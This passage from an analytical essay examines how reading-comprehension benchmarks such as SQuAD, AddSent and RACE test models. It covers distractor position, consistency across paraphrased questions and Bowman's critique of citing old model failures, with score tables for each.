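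Models therefore have to combine the question with the passage to do well on SQuAD. This rules out shortcuts that use only one of them, but a model can still combine them by matching words, and AddSent shows how well that can work. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually well designed, while Jia and Liang call standard tests "overly lenient" on models that use superficial cues. Both can be right because Kaushik and Lipton's test removes the link between question and passage, while Jia and Liang's adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

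Kaushik and Lipton also examined a set of passages from children's books. Each passage has 20 sentences, and the model must fill in a missing word in the sentence that follows. They compared a model given all 20 sentences with one given only the 20th.

| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
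| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

They take this to mean that a model needs only the last sentence to perform comparably. But this model performed poorly even with the whole passage, while a stronger one, the Gated Attention Reader, correctly filled in 74.9% of the missing names. The comparison shows that a weak model got little from the first 19 sentences, not that the task requires only the last one.

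A model that used only the last sentence would depend entirely on position, but it would give the same answer with a distractor at the front or in the middle because it would ignore the distractor either way. A position test can catch this model only if it also puts the distractor at the end and includes ordinary passages with evidence in various places.

### What comprehension would have to include

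Even the best position test covers very little of a passage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, a 2023 study, classifies a question as requiring only "partial comprehension" if a small part of the text is enough to answer it, and "zero comprehension" if general knowledge is enough. The Tesla question requires only one sentence of the passage, so a reader could answer it correctly wherever the distractor was placed, without knowing why Tesla failed to enrol.

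In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) object to tests that collect difficult questions without first deciding what a reader should know. They define a passage's content as the information it expresses, implies or relies on. For stories, they want a reader to know where things are, what happens when, what causes what and why characters act. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out of the house, feels the rain and runs back in. A reader should know that he was in the yard in between, and that he came in because he didn't want to get wet.

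They wrote 201 questions of this kind about two stories from RACE. The questions form 98 groups, and those in each group ask for the same information in different words. XLNet had scored 81.75% on RACE itself.

| | Individual questions | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| People | 96% | 93% |
| Guessing | 15% | 4% |

Dunietz and colleagues describe XLNet's performance as brittle because its score fell by 17 points when it had to get every version right. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since two right answers are harder to get than one. If success on each version were independent, XLNet would get both right about 14% of the time and people 92%. A more informative measure is how often a reader that gets one version right also gets the other, which is about 54% for XLNet and 97% for people if each group is treated as a pair. XLNet was more consistent than chance but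 far less consistent than people, which supports describing its performance as brittle.

The same measure would improve position tests. An experimenter could take the questions a model gets right with the distractor at the end and report how many it still gets right with the distractor at the front. But consistency is only part of what Dunietz and colleagues ask for. A model could be consistent about Tesla's destination and still fail every question about causes or motives.

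Some definitions of understanding can't be tested by looking at a model's answers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses an argument by Bender and Koller that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition but points out that it has no implications for how well a model performs on text-only tasks. The result of a position test therefore wouldn't support or refute the argument.

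### Old failures and newer models

Bowman's main complaint is that researchers cite failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. His first example is Jia and Liang's paper, which tested models that predate modern pretraining but was later used to make claims about "current deep learning systems" in general. Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

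He supports this with AddSent scores of 39 for ReasoNet in 2017, 64 for BERT in 2018 and 69 for XLNet in 2019. The progress is real, but its size depends on the scoring. Majumder and colleagues' BERT scored 40.9 on questions with a distractor and 68.0 when they averaged these with 1,000 ordinary ones. Judging by their counts, about a fifth of AddSent questions have no distractor. Majumder and colleagues' BERT would therefore score about 51 on Jia and Liang's scale, which includes each question once. Bowman's figure of 64 may come from a better-trained BERT or from an average that gives ordinary questions more weight. If the average explains it, the comparison with ReasoNet's 39 overstates the improvement.

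Newer results support only part of Bowman's 2021 warning that there was no reason to expect current models to fail in the same way or to the same degree. The medical models tested in 2026 fail differently from the retrained BiDAF, but distractors still mislead models much stronger than BERT, including Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Bowman also thinks exaggerated criticism backfires. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who insist it understands nothing, and may dismiss their accurate warnings too. A narrow claim about position bias is easier to defend, and a developer can act on it by changing the training data.

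### The strongest claim for each pattern of scores

In this table, "equal" means that the reader gives the same answers to individual questions at every position, not merely that its averages match.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Scores differ between positions | The reader's answers depend partly on position, for an unknown reason. |
| The difference appears after retraining and reverses with the training position | Retraining taught the reader to use position. |
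| Equal and low | The distractor misleads the reader regardless of position. |
| Equal and high | The reader resists this kind of distractor without relying on its position. |
| Equal and high, but low when the added sentence is true | The reader rejects added sentences because of their form. |
| Equal and high, and the answer changes when a new question makes the added sentence the evidence | The reader uses the details that distinguish the two sentences, such as a name or a year. |

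Wang and Bansal's reader trained on appended distractors belongs in the second row. Their reader trained with random placement probably belongs in the fourth, but they published only averages. A reader could produce even the last row's results by matching names, as long as the two sentences name different people. Ruling this out requires distractors that share the question's names, and showing that the reader understands the passage also requires questions about the rest of its content.
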